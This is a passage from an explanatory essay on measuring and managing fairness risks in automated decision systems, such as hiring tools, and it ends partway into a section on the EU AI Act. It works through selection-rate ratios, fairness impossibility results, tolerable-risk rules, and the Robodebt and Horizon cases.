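Many organisations instead use a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK's National Risk Register uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. A matrix avoids multiplying ranks, but its bands can also place a larger risk below a smaller one. Suppose two likelihood bands meet at 10%, and one impact band covers 11 to 100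 people. A 9% chance of harming 90 people then falls in a lower cell than an 11% chance of harming 11 people, although the expected number of victims is 8.1 for the first risk and 1.2 for the second.

### Measuring the gap

The team could measure the disparity instead of rating it. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. For group A this is 120/600 = 20%, and for group B it is 56/400 = 14%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.70. Under the US *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of discrimination, so the tool appears to fail.

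The result is less secure than it looks. If just six of the 176 interviews had gone to group B instead of group A, the ratio would have been 0.82. A *confidence interval* shows how much a ratio like this could vary by chance. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√[(1 − 0.20)/120 + (1 − 0.14)/56] ≈ 0.148.

The natural logarithm of 0.70 is about −0.357. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.94, which extends well below and well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

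The interval does not include 1, which would mean equal treatment. A lottery that ignored group membership would give group B 56 or fewer of the 176 interviews only about one time in a hundred. So the team has good evidence of a gap, but much weaker evidence that it is wide enough to break the rule. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.64 and 0.77, removing the doubt about the threshold.

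The threshold has lost official support. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which set out how employers could show that a hiring test with an unequal effect was related to the job. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion calling the guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office, OPM, removed them from its own regulations. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable under the Civil Rights Act for practices that disadvantage a group without good reason, but they now have less official guidance for judging whether 0.70 is too low.

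### Chance and ignorance

The interval from 0.52 to 0.94 covers only one kind of uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) separates *stochastic* uncertainty, which comes from random variation between similar cases, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough about the world. The employer's figures contain both. Another 1,000 applicants would have different CVs and produce a slightly different ratio, which the interval allows for. But the failure mode concerns *qualified* applicants, while the selection rates count everybody, and the interval does not allow for the possibility that the two groups differed in their qualifications.

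A team that is unsure because of chance can collect more of the same data, but a team that lacks knowledge needs a different kind of study, such as having experienced recruiters assess a sample of rejected CVs without knowing the applicants' groups. Touzet and colleagues regard lack of knowledge as the main kind of uncertainty about advanced AI, partly because the technology has little history and outsiders cannot examine many of the models. An occurrence rating of 2 for the ranking tool is a guess made without enough knowledge, but on the form it looks the same as a 2 based on a count of leaky seals.

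Wilson and colleagues borrow their distinction from risk science, which grew out of work on problems such as nuclear accidents and food safety. They define risk as a combination of how severe and how uncertain the consequences are, and check whether researchers who test hiring software for fairness report both. The paper lists 21 fairness metrics from 22 studies, although its abstract gives the number of metrics as 22.

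By the paper's count, 20 of the 21 metrics describe only how severe the unfairness is. The test is whether a metric is a valid probability, meaning that its values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across all possible outcomes. The ratio of selection rates fails the second condition. The one metric that passes measures how well a computer can guess a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the other information the hiring tool uses.

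This test is rather strict, because a ratio can have an interval around it without being a probability, as the employer's 0.70 shows. How researchers used the metrics is more telling. Of 28 evaluations, 21 (75%) gave single figures without indicating how much they might vary, and only four of the other seven indicated this for every result. In an initial reading, Wilson and colleagues found no studies that formally expressed what the researchers did not know. These were academic studies, so they don't show what vendors do, but a team that searched the literature for an occurrence rating would usually find a measure of severity instead.

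### A test with equally qualified applicants

To show what better reporting would look like, Wilson and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by two of them, in which three language models ranked résumés for real job advertisements in nine occupations. The researchers took résumés without names and added 80 names that suggested Black men, Black women, white men or white women. The candidates for each job were therefore equally qualified by design, whereas the employer's figures leave open whether its applicants were.

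The original study reported, for example, that white names had an advantage of about 10% over Black names when one model, GritLM, screened accountants and auditors. It also reported that white names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. The first result measures only severity, and the second only likelihood.

In the reanalysis of GritLM's treatment of white and Black men, when an employer selects the top 50 candidates, the ratio of selection rates averaged 0.763, with a 95% interval of 0.759 to 0.768. In individual cases it ranged from 0.042 to 1.0, and it fell below 0.8 in 55% of them. Wilson and colleagues also applied another common standard, statistical significance. With 50 places, this sets the threshold at 20 candidates against 30, or 0.666, and by that standard harm occurred in 21% of cases. Allowing for both chance and the choice of threshold, they put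 the probability of harm between 20% and 57%.

Some of this may be noise. The ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher one, so chance can only pull it down from 1. A lottery that picked 50 people from 40 in each group would produce a ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. That is well below 55%, so the experiment still points to bias, but not every case below the threshold should be blamed on the model.

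Wilson and colleagues also propose a one-page summary, the AI Risk Report Card, for readers who are not researchers. It has six parts: the activity, the possible consequence, its severity, the stochastic uncertainty, the epistemic uncertainty and an overall level of risk. The card improves on an RPN by keeping severity and the two uncertainties separate, so a reader can see which contributes most to the result. Wilson and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether the card is useful.

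The paper's own example suggests some caution. The card for GritLM describes the stochastic uncertainty as "minimal variability", which is true of the average, but an applicant for a particular job faces a ratio that could be anything from 0.04 to 1.0. The card then combines moderate harm with weak knowledge into an overall verdict of "very high risk". The criteria in the paper's appendix give the same combination as an example of *moderate* risk, two grades lower. One could defend the verdict by pointing to the extreme ratios in some cases. Still, the card's last line again reduces everything to one grade, and even careful authors chose a grade that doesn't match their own example.

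Experiments like this can at least narrow the range of occurrence ratings. If the ranking team defines the failure as a ratio below 0.8 in a hiring round and finds that it happens 55% of the time, the first University of Idaho scale gives a 10. With a threshold of 0.666 and a frequency of 21%, it gives an 8, so the ratings span a much smaller range than 2 to 10. Wilson and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as a gap in knowledge, because there is no evidence that 0.8 captures unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this. More résumés would show more precisely how often the ratio falls below each threshold, but not how large a gap group B should have to accept.

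## Who decides what counts as unfair, and how much is acceptable?

To fill in a hazard table, a team must decide which harms count and how much risk to accept. For the applicant-ranking tool, people may dispute both decisions. The gap in selection rates is only one way to compare the two groups, and researchers have proposed dozens of others. Some of these measures conflict, so a team that removes one kind of unfairness can create another.

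### Three reasonable demands that conflict

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for jobs, and 60 of those from group A and 30 of those from group B are qualified. The employer might ask three things of the tool:

- Selection should mean the same thing for both groups. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.
- Qualified applicants from both groups should be equally likely to miss out. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects.
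- Unqualified applicants from both groups should be equally likely to get through. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects.

Suppose the tool meets the first two demands, with a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 20% in both groups. In group A, it selects 48 of the 60 qualified applicants. Since they make up 75% of those selected, it selects 64 people in total, including 16 of the 40 unqualified applicants (40%). In group B, it selects 24 of the 30 qualified applicants and 32 people in total, including 8 of the 70 unqualified applicants (about 11%). An unqualified applicant from group A is therefore three and a half times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

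Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

p is the *base rate*, the share of the group that is qualified. The first factor is the number of qualified applicants for each unqualified one, which is 1.5 in group A and about 0.43 in group B. The second is the number of unqualified applicants selected for each qualified applicant selected, which is 1/3 here. The third is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the second and third factors are the same too. So the false positive rates must differ if the base rates do, unless the tool selects no unqualified applicants or no qualified ones.

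Suppose the team treats the gap between 40% and 11% as a hazard and removes it by letting through more unqualified applicants from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 16 | 8 | 28 |
| PPV | 75% | 75% | 46% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% | 20% |
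| FPR | 40% | 11% | 40% |

The error rates now match, and the ratio of selection rates rises from 0.50 to 0.81, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. But fewer than half of the people selected from group B are now qualified, compared with three quarters in group A. Recruiters who notice this have a reason to discount the tool's recommendations for group B, including those for the 24 people who are qualified. With an FMEA that gives each kind of unfairness its own row, the team would see the first hazard disappear but would discover the second only if it rated every other row again.

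The same conflict lay behind a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova found evidence for both claims in the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an equally reliable label had to produce unequal error rates. Moving the cut-off for "high risk" did not remove the imbalance. Errors also matter more here than in hiring, where a false positive gives an applicant an undeserved interview, because they may take away a defendant's freedom.

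*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The score must be *calibrated*, so that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified in each group. Qualified people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must unqualified people. A method can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. This applies to human judgement too, so an employer could not avoid the problem by replacing the tool with a panel of recruiters.

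### Can the measures be reconciled?

An employer will rarely have equal base rates or perfect predictions, but may not need the measures to be exactly equal across groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a computer to count the combinations of PPV, FNR and FPR that would be fair within a given tolerance. Allowing differences of up to ten percentage points instead of none raised the number from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations were still fair when the base rates differed by less than 20 points. The measures also tended to be easier to reconcile when fewer people were selected, which is encouraging for an employer with few interviews to offer.

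The two groups of invented applicants have base rates 30 points apart, so their false positive rates remain far apart even with a five-point tolerance on PPV and FNR. If the PPV is 77.5% in group A and 72.5% in group B, and the FNR is 22.5% in group A and 17.5% in group B, the false positive rates are still about 34% in group A and 13% in group B.

Bell and colleagues also looked for fair lists in five real data sets. For employment in New York, where the base rates for men and women differ by 4.4 percentage points, they found fair lists of every length they tried. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates for rural and urban pupils are 27% and 9%, they found none. Their search used the true outcomes. Showing that a fair list exists in this way is easier than building a tool that can find one from CVs.

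*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist can certify fairness, even when base rates are equal. If the two groups' data differ in any way, some further test will reveal a difference, however many tests the tool has passed. This idea of fairness is demanding because it counts differences that nobody would object to, such as which streets the applicants live on. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every tool is unfair. But however many fairness checks a team adds to its table, it can't prove that the list is complete, so somebody has to decide which differences matter.

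One common answer is to choose the fairness measure to fit the context. Bell and colleagues describe a school that uses an algorithm to offer extra tutoring. The school would particularly want to avoid passing over pupils who need help, so the false negative rate matters. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit decisions about jobs and university places, but are hard to justify as a goal when predicting crime. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann, 2022) offers a procedure that begins with a moral assessment of the situation and then matches it to a statistical measure.

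For the ranking tool, this reasoning might favour equal false negative rates, because a qualified person who misses an interview loses a real opportunity, while interviewing an unqualified person mostly takes an hour of the employer's time. The original tool meets this standard, with a false negative rate of 20% in each group. But that rate depends on who is judged "qualified". If the judgement comes from managers who underrated group B in the past, its true base rate may be higher than 30%, and the 20% leaves out people whom the managers wrongly dismissed. A procedure like Baumann's can make the team explain its choice, and the team can record why it thinks a remaining difference is justified, but neither step will persuade everybody.

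Another reply is that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with an example about coin flips. In a simplified version, everyone in two rooms holds a coin marked with its chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above half. It ignores which room people are in, and no algorithm could do better. In one room, half the coins are marked 60% and half 40%. In the other, half are marked 90% and half 10%. The algorithm will wrongly predict heads for 40% of the coins that land tails in the first room, but for only 10% in the second. If this algorithm is fair, unequal error rates cannot be unfair in themselves. Hedden thinks calibration is the only statistical criterion that might be necessary for fairness.

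Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, doubts that calibration can do this, because everyone belongs to many groups. A score can be calibrated for men and women, and for older and younger people, but still be misleading for older women. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, since the people a predictor gets wrong can always be defined as a group. An employer need not worry about such a contrived group, but older women are a real group with a long history of trouble in job interviews, and the employer can't work out which groups to check from statistics alone.

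Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the dilemma arises because researchers look at a single decision in isolation. Green recommends reducing the inequalities that exist before the decision and the harm that follows an unfavourable one. The employer could ask why only 30 applicants from group B count as qualified, and might find that its job advertisement requires a degree the work doesn't need. It could also let rejected applicants take a short practical test. The formula would still hold, but the first change can bring the base rates closer together and the second makes a low score less harmful. Both are changes to the employer's policy, so a team whose table covers only the software may never consider them.

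### How much risk is tolerable?

Once a team has chosen its measures, it still has to decide when to stop improving the tool. Safety engineers normally accept some risk. A common rule is to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which favours safety by requiring each further precaution unless its cost would far outweigh the safety it adds.

As a precaution against unfair rejections by the ranking tool in the latest hiring round, a second recruiter could read the 344 rejected CVs from group B. At ten minutes each, this would take about 57 hours. If it restored all of the roughly 14 interviews that group B lost, each would take about four hours. Under ALARP, the employer has to ask whether four hours is grossly too much for a fair chance of a job. The question is useful, and many people would say no, but the employer can answer it only by putting some value on that chance.

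*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) defends this kind of weighing and compares it with negligence law, in which courts consider how likely and how severe a harm is, what precautions would cost, and how far they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless. Similarly, an imperfect ranking tool might treat group B better than the recruiters it replaces did. If the recruiters' choices had produced a ratio of selection rates of 0.50 and the tool's ratio is 0.70, banning the tool would hurt the people the ban was meant to protect. Weighing can also count against a system whose provider has done everything technically possible to reduce a risk, because the benefits may still be too small to justify the risk that remains.

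They also warn that rules against considering cost can lead people to consider it covertly. In 2010 the European Commission objected to a medical device standard that treated the European requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" as much the same as ALARP. The revised European version told manufacturers to leave out economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices then complained that it was unclear when to stop reducing risks, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

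One objection to such trade-offs is that they share gains and losses unevenly. Suppose the tool saves the employer £50,000 and gives all 1,000 applicants a faster answer. Together, these benefits might outweigh 14 lost interviews. But the people who lost the interviews did not agree to give them up for everyone else's convenience, and if the tool is biased, the same group will probably lose out again in the next round. A right against discrimination is supposed to protect people from having their losses justified by other people's gains. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) bases this argument on dignity. It reasons that fundamental rights guarantee everyone a minimum standard of treatment, so accepting a leftover risk to those rights can mean letting some people fall below it.

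European law partly follows each view. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that it also allows exceptions, which lawmakers justified by balancing the harm to rights against important public interests. Perhaps the most defensible position combines the two views by setting a minimum standard that must be met whatever the benefits, and weighing harms against benefits above it. People would then disagree about whether the loss of the 14 missing interviews falls below that minimum. ALARP cannot settle that disagreement, because it assumes that people may be asked to bear the risk.

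The Act leaves much of the decision to companies. Providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, will have to make sure that the remaining risks are acceptable. Jonas Schuett, in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), defines acceptable risk as what people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The Act leaves the details to technical standards. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft standard, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify any acceptable levels.

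Anita Prinzie, who contributed to two of the standards for the Act, asked for help with this problem on a public forum. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, Prinzie says that there are many methods for setting acceptable risks to health and safety, but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking. If a system wrongly rejects a student, its benefits to other people typically cannot make up for infringing that student's right to education. The only reply suggested a draft on artificial intelligence in network management and, more promisingly, involving the people affected.

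Fraser and Bello y Villarino partly share the critics' worry about leaving these judgements to providers, who save money whenever they resolve a doubt in their own favour. The European Commission once called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want regulators to give detailed guidance or take part in the judgement, and want affected people to have a meaningful say. Their defence of weighing costs and benefits depends on this, because a company that does the weighing alone can call almost anything reasonable.

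### Should the system exist?

Sometimes people object to the purpose of a system, and no level of accuracy would satisfy them. Rismani and colleagues give the example of automated gender classification, in which software typically labels people as men or women from photographs of their faces. They think FMEA or STPA could make such a system only marginally safer, and could not address concerns about whether gender classification should be automated at all.

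An FMEA would start with the function "label face as man or woman". One failure mode would be "labels a woman as a man", and a sensible control would be to test the software on people of different ages and skin colours. That could reduce a real harm, but critics object that a person's gender is not visible in an image, and that software should not assign one without asking the person. For a transgender or non-binary person, a more accurate version may impose the wrong category more consistently. The team could add a third label, but the software would still be inferring gender from a face.

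A team could list the objection in its hazard analysis as "software assigns people a gender without asking". This hazard occurs every time the system works, so the only complete control is to remove the function. A hazard analysis can therefore end with a recommendation not to build something, but only if the team already accepts that the assignment is a harm, and supporters and critics disagree about that. Whether people see it as a harm may also depend on the use. Someone who would accept software that estimates how often women appear in films might reject the same software at the door of a changing room.

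Nobody designed these methods to decide what society should permit. Legislatures do that, as when the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. But people can mistake a completed table for permission to use the system. An employer with a well-documented tool for ranking applicants may never consider alternatives such as a lottery among all those who meet the stated requirements. An FMEA of the tool would not suggest a lottery, because it already includes "sort list" among the tool's functions.

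### What do affected people add?

If experts can't derive the list of harms or the acceptable level from a formula, it matters who takes part in the decision. Affected people know things that a project team may not. An applicant who uses a screen reader may know that the online form loses half of each answer. Someone who spent five years caring for a parent can explain why a gap in a CV is weak evidence of ability. Affected people can also say which loss they mind most, and they may question a system's purpose when everyone else involved has a job that depends on it.

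Many existing procedures make little room for them. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) report that they had earlier reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risks and found that many considered too narrow a range of stakeholders. The practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed wanted to involve communities but often lacked the time and money. A complaint to the European Ombudsman raised similar doubts about the committee that writes the standards for the AI Act, questioning how transparent its work is and how varied its experts are.

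It is harder to show that including affected people changes the result of an analysis. Lee and colleagues examined what frameworks cover, and Rismani and colleagues asked practitioners for their opinions. Both give reasons to expect that narrow teams miss harms, but neither compared analyses done with and without affected people. The COMPAS dispute suggests that a different point of view can change what an analysis finds. Northpointe defended the tool by measuring how reliable its labels were, which is what a judge would want to know. ProPublica looked at what happened to defendants who did not reoffend, and found a disparity that Northpointe's measure could not reveal. But ProPublica's reporters were not defendants, and a single case can't show how often a different point of view would uncover something new.

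A better test would give the same system to several teams, include affected people in half of the teams, and compare the hazards they find and the changes the developer then makes. The second comparison matters because a company can consult people and then ignore them. For the ranking tool, the employer could show applicants the table of error rates and ask which version they would choose. Applicants from group A might well prefer the original, and those from group B the changed version. The employer would then understand the stakes much better, but would still have to choose a version and defend that choice to the people who lost out.

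## Why do unlawful decisions and missing accountability escape a risk table?

An employer that can defend its choice of fairness measure may still wrong the applicants it rejects, for example by refusing to give them reasons or a way to appeal. Such wrongs are hard to enter in a risk table even when they affect hundreds of thousands of people, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Robodebt is a useful case because it used simple automation and no machine learning, so a complicated model could not have hidden the problem.

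### How Robodebt turned truthful reports into debts

Australians on income support report what they earn each fortnight, and their payments depend on it. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual figures from the tax office, looking for people who had earned more than they admitted. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal investigation, describes the method:

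1. Take the person's employment income for the whole tax year.
2. Divide it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. Compare the average with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they cannot, demand repayment of the benefits that the extra income would have ruled out.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The program divides the A$26,000 on the tax record by 26 and counts the person as having hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. Say the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (these rates are invented). Someone earning A$1,000 would get only A$50, so the program calculates an overpayment of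 A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights, even though the person owes nothing.

The average would be right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but a tax record would show the same A$26,000 for someone who earned that total unevenly. Most recipients' earnings vary a lot within a year, as Clarke, Michael and Abbas point out in *Robodebt* (2023).

The program worked as designed and every division by 26 was correct, but the method was unlawful. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", a finding Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the inquiry found that averaging did not follow the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, that the results were frequently inaccurate, and that the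 demands caused recipients and their families suffering.

Clarke and colleagues report that the department sent letters to more than a million current and former recipients and raised debts against 433,000 of them. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. According to The New Daily (2023), the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government settled with victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020.

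Some officials knew of the legal problem from the start. In 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received advice that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. After public criticism, the Human Services department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. It ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

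The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people and found in 2026 that two officials had acted corruptly. One had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made to the investigation cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

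### Legality is mostly a yes-or-no matter

An FMEA team could have given Robodebt a row for "debt has no legal basis". Suppose the team rates it 9 for severity, 10 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which gives an RPN of 450. The department then cuts back its use of averaging until only one letter in 100,000 depends on it. On the first University of Idaho scale, occurrence falls to 2 and the RPN to 90, below the 125 that triggered action in ASQ's tablet-packaging example. Yet for every million letters it sent, the department would still demand money from ten people without any right to do so. Most engineers would accept that failure rate for a leaking seal, but those ten people have the same complaint as the hundreds of thousands before them.

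Judges often weigh whether an interference with someone's rights is proportionate to its purpose, which is a matter of degree, but they then rule the interference lawful or unlawful. Lawyers can be unsure how a court will rule, but their uncertainty reflects what they don't know, not how often something happens.

The likelihood column may also come to mean the likelihood of losing in court. In *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a dissertation on algorithms in government, Nouws (2026) reports that when people appealed against Robodebt decisions, the benefits agency Centrelink settled with them individually, which halted the proceedings. Each settlement made an adverse ruling less likely, so a table of legal risks would have shown an improvement while the agency kept sending unlawful demands.

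A sensible reply is that legality should be a condition the system must meet before anyone rates risks, rather than one of the scores, much as a pressure vessel has to comply with a building code whatever its RPN. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a similar check for government budgets, in which every new policy proposal would state whether it needs a change in the law and go to ministers with any legal advice on that question.

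This deals with the arithmetic, but it still relies on people to pass on what they know. In 2015 the officials who had the advice did not need a guide word to find the danger, because it was already recorded.

### A correct decision can still wrong someone

Suppose two people receive Robodebt letters. One owes nothing, and the other hid income and owes the amount stated. Neither can check the claim, because the letters did not explain the basis for the debts, as the University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes. In an FMEA, the effect on the first person is easy to record, because they pay money they do not owe. The effect column is empty for the second person because the amount is correct. But both were entitled to know why the government wanted their money and to respond before it took any.

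FMEA can treat reasons and appeals as controls that expose mistakes and so lower the detection rating, and a team that finds a weak appeals process should certainly raise that rating. But exposing mistakes is only part of why reasons and appeals matter. Engineers may replace a control with a cheaper one that works equally well, so if an automatic check caught as many errors as hearings did, the table would contain no argument for keeping the hearings. The person who has to find several thousand dollars would still have a reason to want a hearing, because they may want to tell someone with the power to change the decision that they were ill or misunderstood the form, and to hear an answer.

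Robodebt also shows how easily a team could overrate such a control by checking only that it exists. In principle, recipients could correct any averaging error by sending in evidence, but Nouws reports that they had to account for their income over the previous seven years, and some could not get records from former employers. The agency communicated through an online portal that fewer than half of Australians used at the time. If a recipient did not reply, the debt stood.

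Giving reasons is harder still when a system ranks people. The employer in the running example has 176 interviews to offer, so the applicant in 177th place misses out. The true reason is that 176 other people scored higher, and the same CV would have succeeded in a weaker field. Nouws and Dobbe (2024) point out in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration* that in public systems, too, whether a model selects a citizen can depend on how that citizen differs from everyone else in the data. The employer can still tell applicants which qualifications counted, and probably should, but nobody can fully explain a rejection from the applicant's CV alone.

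### Accountability is not a component

An organisation is accountable only if someone has to explain its decisions and someone else can correct or penalise them. Accountability is a relationship between people and institutions, and it can be missing even if everybody does their own job.

Suppose the applicant ranked 177th asks why they were rejected. The recruiter says the tool produced the ranking. The employer says a vendor built the tool. The vendor says it only supplies scores, and that the employer decides whom to interview. All of this is true. Even if the vendor had done a complete FMEA of its software and the employer had done one of its hiring process, the applicant would still have no answer.

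Nouws and Dobbe give several reasons why AI widens such gaps. The data may come from another department and the software from a long chain of suppliers, none of whom feels responsible for the decision. Discretion also moves from the official at the counter to the system's designers, whom the public never meets.

A team could treat accountability as a function by adding the step "review complaint" to an FMEA of the process, with failure modes such as "nobody reads it" and "reply comes too late". This would improve many complaints departments, but a review can work as designed without reaching the cause of the complaints. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, paid smaller grants to students who lived with their parents, and used an algorithm to select students who might be lying about their address. Staff narrowed down the selection, and outside investigators visited the homes. Students who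 went to court often won. Yet Nouws and Dobbe report that the agency had not checked the system for bias, and that it took years before lawyers and journalists noticed how many of the accused had a migration background. The courts corrected individual decisions, but the selection method stayed in place.

The British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, had ordinary software faults that recorded non-existent shortfalls in the accounts of local branches. A good failure analysis might have caught some of these faults. According to Nouws, the false shortfalls led to theft convictions because the Post Office investigated and prosecuted its own branch managers, under a legal presumption that computers were reliable. The managers complained separately and did not know how many others had the same problem. A software engineer could have fixed the faults but could not have appointed an independent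 prosecutor.

Robodebt had an independent reviewer, the Ombudsman, who investigated and published a report on time. A table of controls would therefore have marked independent review as complete by April 2017, even though the Ombudsman reached the wrong conclusion, partly because officials misled the office.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which address these weaknesses. It proposed giving people a clear route to a review of automated decisions, having departments publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and giving a public body the power to audit automated decision-making. It also proposed publishing important tribunal rulings on benefits, so that one person's successful appeal could help the next person. In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney judges that the reforms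 protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

### Arbitrary conduct as a hazard

Nouws and Dobbe try to make these wrongs something safety engineering can address. They start from the rule of law, the principle that officials must follow the law and not their own wishes. Its opposite is arbitrary conduct, and they draw on legal philosophers to distinguish four forms of it, which can overlap and may not be the only ones. The Robodebt examples in the last column apply these four forms to the facts above.

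| Form of arbitrary conduct | How it arises in a public AI system | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Officials act on their own will, without a proper basis in rules or reasons | Staff use results selectively to confirm their own views, or accept faulty results uncritically; designers distort the law when they turn it into software | Designers replaced actual fortnightly income with an average |
| People cannot take part in a decision or contest it | Responsibility is unclear, or lies with outside suppliers; designers make value choices without a political mandate | Recipients had to disprove a claim that nobody had explained |
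| People cannot predict or understand what officials do | The system is too complex for citizens, and sometimes for its operators | A truthful report could lead to a debt years later |
| A decision is unfair in the particular case | Biased data, statistical errors, or a design that ignores circumstances | Someone who lost a job halfway through the year counted as a steady earner |

They then restate all four together as a kind of hazard, a state in which an organisation can act arbitrarily. The resulting losses are harm to citizens and an undesirable imbalance of power between them and the government.

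For Robodebt, an analyst might state the hazard as "The department can demand repayment on the basis of an average alone, and the recipient cannot find out why." This hazard existed before the first letter went out, just as a full kettle is a hazard before any child pulls the cord. It would have existed even if the first thousand debts had all been correct. This wording avoids two of the difficulties with the FMEA row, because the analyst doesn't have to estimate how often the hazard leads to a wrong amount, and the hazard also covers people who really owe the money.

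Describing the hazard also helps the team look for remedies. Nouws and Dobbe borrow an order of preference from safety engineering: remove the hazard if possible, otherwise make it less likely, and failing that, limit the damage. The department could have removed its hazard by preventing the program from issuing a debt without payslips for the fortnights in question. Failing that, an official could have checked each case. As a last resort, the department could have stopped collecting money while a recipient disputed the debt. All three measures are practical, and the first would have prevented most of the harm.

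Nouws and Dobbe acknowledge, however, that their approach will not be straightforward to apply, and legal scholars have not agreed on what counts as arbitrary. The chapter is conceptual, so it offers no evidence that a team using this vocabulary would find more problems than a team of competent administrative lawyers. To call an imbalance of power "undesirable", someone must also decide how much power a government should have over its citizens, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

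Nouws's dissertation develops the argument further by comparing Robodebt, DUO and Horizon with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk model contributed to false accusations of fraud. It also adds a stage between arbitrary conduct and harm, the "Kafkaesque situation", in which a person faces a system they cannot understand or get a response from. This stage is useful because it describes what has already gone wrong for someone who has not yet lost any money.

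The dissertation's other addition concerns designers, whom the 2024 chapter already mentions. It traces arbitrary conduct to two weaknesses in how they work. First, designers may settle political questions themselves because politicians have avoided those questions or given vague instructions. Second, lawyers, policy staff and programmers may each produce reasonable work that does not fit together. For example, an appeals procedure that reviews one case at a time is poorly suited to software that makes the same mistake in thousands of cases.

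### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes fundamental rights part of risk management. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to identify and evaluate known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to take measures against them. Providers must repeat this throughout the system's life and account for foreseeable misuse.

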